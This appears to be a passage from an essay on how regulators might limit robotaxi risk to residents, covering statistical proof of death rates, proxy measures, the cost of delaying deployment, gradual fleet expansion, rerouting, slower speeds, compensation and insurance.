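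Many safety measures can't be bought in small amounts, so giving residents' deaths more weight may change nothing or a great deal. Suppose that a better sensor would cost $25 million a year and prevent the fleet's one resident death. With a weight of two, the death counts as $20 million and the company doesn't need to buy the sensor. With a weight of three, the death counts as $30 million, so the company has to buy it, and resident deaths fall to almost zero. A regulator that wants residents to face a tenth of a rider's risk should therefore set that limit directly, because no weight guarantees it.

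HSE has used factors that work much like weights. When some of its inspectors judge whether a precaution is too expensive to require, they start from figures that HSE submitted to the Sizewell B inquiry. These allow a precaution to cost up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. They are rules of thumb, and HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

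The factor for low risks to the public is smaller than the maximum for workers, so the size of the risk seems to matter at least as much as who agreed to it. For high risks, dividing the public's factor of ten by the workers' maximum of three gives a relative weight of 3.3. Under the square-root formula, this weight lowers the rate by a factor of 1.8, far less than the tenfold gap between HSE's ceilings for workers and the public.

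### How many miles it takes to prove a rate

If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). For 95 per cent confidence, a regulator looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance. That happens when *rn* equals ln 20, or about 3, so

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The invented fleet would need the following distances without a death in the relevant group:

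| What the company wants to show | Clean miles needed | Years of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 resident death per 500 million miles | 1.5 billion | 3 |
| Fewer than 1 rider death per billion miles | 3 billion | 6 |
| Fewer than 1 resident death per 10 billion miles | 30 billion | 60 |

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did this calculation for the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that driverless cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Even a record of no deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would show only that the rate is below about one death per 90 million miles.

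A safe fleet can easily fail such a test. A fleet that killed residents at the permitted rate would have a 5 per cent chance of completing 1.5 billion miles without killing one. The chance would be 22 per cent for a fleet twice as safe and 74 per cent for one ten times as safe. A single death raises the distance needed to about 2.4 billion miles.

It takes three years without a resident death to show that the company meets the limit, but evidence that its fleet is too dangerous can arrive much sooner. If the true rate is one resident death a year, there is only about a 2 per cent chance of four or more in the same year, so one year that bad is enough to justify suspending the company's permit.

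A safety researcher's mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that a regulator should consider more than a car's mileage, because any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. Suppose engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the taxis kill one resident per 5 billion miles and a 10 per cent chance that they kill one per 250 million. After a year without a death, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls from 10 to 1.6 per cent. If the taxis kill one resident that year, that chance rises to 25 per cent.

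*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found a similar asymmetry with a more careful version of this method. The prior evidence substantially reduced the miles needed if nobody died, but in an example with 43 deaths, the method required 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives. Prior confidence is useful, but the company's engineers shouldn't be the only people who decide how much to assume.

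Software updates make proof even harder. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. If the invented company updates its software every three months, each version drives only 125 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, the company can show only that the rate is below one death per 42 million miles. Waymo pools data across its releases, as researchers did across several manufacturers when they studied emergency braking systems. Pooling is reasonable when updates make small improvements, but the average could hide a bad update for months.

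### Injuries, near misses and simulation

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a regulator can measure their rate sooner. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of human driving, or about 70 for every death. If the taxis had the same ratio of injuries to deaths, a limit of one resident death per 500 million miles would correspond to about one resident injury per 7 million. The company could then show that it meets the limit by driving 21 million miles without injuring a resident, which would take about two weeks.

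The proportion may well be different for automated cars. Waymo had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers, but 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which suggests that its remaining injuries are milder. The second figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected. The mix of crashes also changed, as injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent but front-to-rear ones fell by only 48 per cent. Pedestrians have no seat belts or airbags, so a regulator would need a separate estimate of how often their injuries are fatal.

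Near misses are even more common. If there is one death for every 3,000 near misses, one resident death a year corresponds to 3,000 near misses, which the company can count accurately. But if there is actually one death for every 300, those 3,000 near misses mean ten deaths. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) similarly criticizes counting how often a human has to take over, since a car tested on easy roads could have a perfect record and still be unsafe in heavy traffic.

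Companies can also test their cars in simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in each driver's place. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only automated cars make, such as pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

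Simulation can expose a bad system quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only six of the 14 skills tested, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the simulated pedestrians may be more predictable than real ones.

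Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates of risk, which is a good reason to pay an independent tester.

### What waiting costs

While a regulator waits for safer automated cars or better evidence, people keep driving themselves. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used to estimate how such a delay would affect road deaths in the United States. In one scenario, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070.

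In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, early introduction saved more lives in the long run. This result depends largely on the assumption that cars improve by driving. In the first scenario, the cars are nearly perfect five years before the cautious regulator in the second allows any on the road, so waiting gains almost nothing. The estimates cover total road deaths, so they don't show whether pedestrians would gain as much as people in cars.

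The choice between 10 and 90 per cent is also partly out of date. Nobody put automated cars on general sale in 2020, and Waymo's small fleets already have a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. The more pressing choice is how fast to expand a fleet that looks much safer but has driven too few miles for its death rate to be established.

Kalra thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. Liu and colleagues, whose surveys produced the "four to five times as safe" figure, make a similar objection to early release. (Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company, which RAND disclosed, adding that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.)

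American drivers killed 1.19 people per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. At that rate, they would kill about six people a year over the invented fleet's 500 million miles. Suppose the taxis would kill 0.3 residents and 0.2 riders a year, and every taxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. Each year of delay would then lead to about 5.5 more deaths.

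If three years of extra engineering cut resident deaths from 0.3 to 0.05 a year, the delay would lead to about 16 deaths and then prevent one every four years. It would take about 65 years for the lives saved to match the lives lost. Waiting also wouldn't produce the missing proof, because that requires more miles driven without incident.

Advocates tend to overstate the early losses by assuming a large fleet from the start. The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, which estimates the lives lost to delay in Washington, assumes automated cars drive 10 per cent of the city's miles. Its creators, who support deployment, acknowledge that real use would grow gradually.

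Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* contrasts two medical analogies for automated driving. A neurosurgeon argued that cities should expand it quickly, just as doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. A forthcoming book on the subject objects that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

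The neurosurgeon has the stronger statistical argument, because a drug trial compares deaths among people who get the drug with deaths among those who don't. But pedestrians in a robotaxi city, unlike patients in a trial, haven't agreed to take part. That is a strong reason for caution when nobody knows how dangerous the taxis are, but it weakens as the evidence improves, because the pedestrians whom human drivers kill during a delay didn't consent either.

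A gradual expansion can limit the harm if the taxis turn out to be dangerous. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) discusses this approach, called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company uses its record so far to justify the next increase in driving. To be 95 per cent confident of no more than one expected resident death next year, the regulator can let the fleet drive a third as many miles as it has already driven without killing a resident. Starting from 150 million such miles, the company could drive 50 million in the first year and would reach 500 million a year in its ninth if it killed no residents.

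Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components. At that level, the fleet could reach 500 million miles a year in its second year. A regulator therefore has to decide both how much risk residents should bear and how confident it must be that the fleet stays within that limit. The confidence level may affect the pace of expansion more than the limit does.

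### Protecting bystanders without a lower rate

Making the whole fleet 20 times safer is an expensive way to protect a few streets. If 1,000 people living near the depot have 20 times the average exposure, they account for only 2 per cent of total exposure. The company could move the depot or reroute the taxis until these people faced no more than the average risk. The fleet could then kill about one resident a year, instead of one every 20 years, without exceeding anyone's personal limit. The regulator would have to check that the traffic hadn't simply moved to another residential street.

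Lower speeds protect people outside the taxi but lengthen the passenger's trip. *Evidence Over Ideology* (2026), an assessment of traffic restrictions and 20 mph limits in London, uses official British values of about £1.96 million for preventing a death and £20 for an hour of travel time. If the taxis slow from 25 to 15 miles an hour on 1 per cent of their miles, with one passenger in each, they add about 133,000 hours of travel time a year, worth £2.7 million.

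If only deaths count, the slower speed would have to save 1.4 residents a year to be worth the delay, or only 0.14 if residents' deaths are given a weight of ten. Preventing serious injuries, valued at about £220,000 each, would also help justify the slower speed. Such results depend heavily on the length of the delay, and *Evidence Over Ideology* had no measurements to support its own assumption of two minutes per vehicle. A robotaxi company could measure the delay from its trip records.

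Warnings are cheap but give less protection. A sound or light on the taxi can help a pedestrian get out of the way, although a light doesn't help a blind pedestrian. A published map of routes can help a parent choose a safer walk to school. These warnings make the risk somewhat easier to avoid, so exposure is a little less involuntary, but people who have been warned still haven't consented.

A per-mile charge can compensate residents for the risk. At one resident death per 500 million miles and $10 million per death, the expected harm is two cents a mile. A charge of that size would raise $10 million a year, enough to pay every resident $10. If payments were proportional to exposure, people near the depot would get $200 each. Compensation partly answers the complaint that residents get nothing from the taxis, but they still can't refuse the arrangement.

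The company could instead pay only the people it injures. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) puts the settlement for the pedestrian dragged by a Cruise taxi at roughly $10 million. Two cents a mile would cover one such payment a year, so compensation alone may give a profitable company little reason to prevent injuries like this one.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims were paid even if the company went bankrupt. Insurers could also charge more for dangerous software or dangerous streets, which would reward the company for reducing the risk to bystanders. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models.

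Insurers do not yet think they have enough data to set such prices. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that an American insurers' association wants credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) had to estimate how far Waymo's cars drove in four cities during its study period, and its estimates give between 4.8 and 6.3 reported crashes per million miles. To price the risk to people near a depot, an insurer would need mileage for individual streets.
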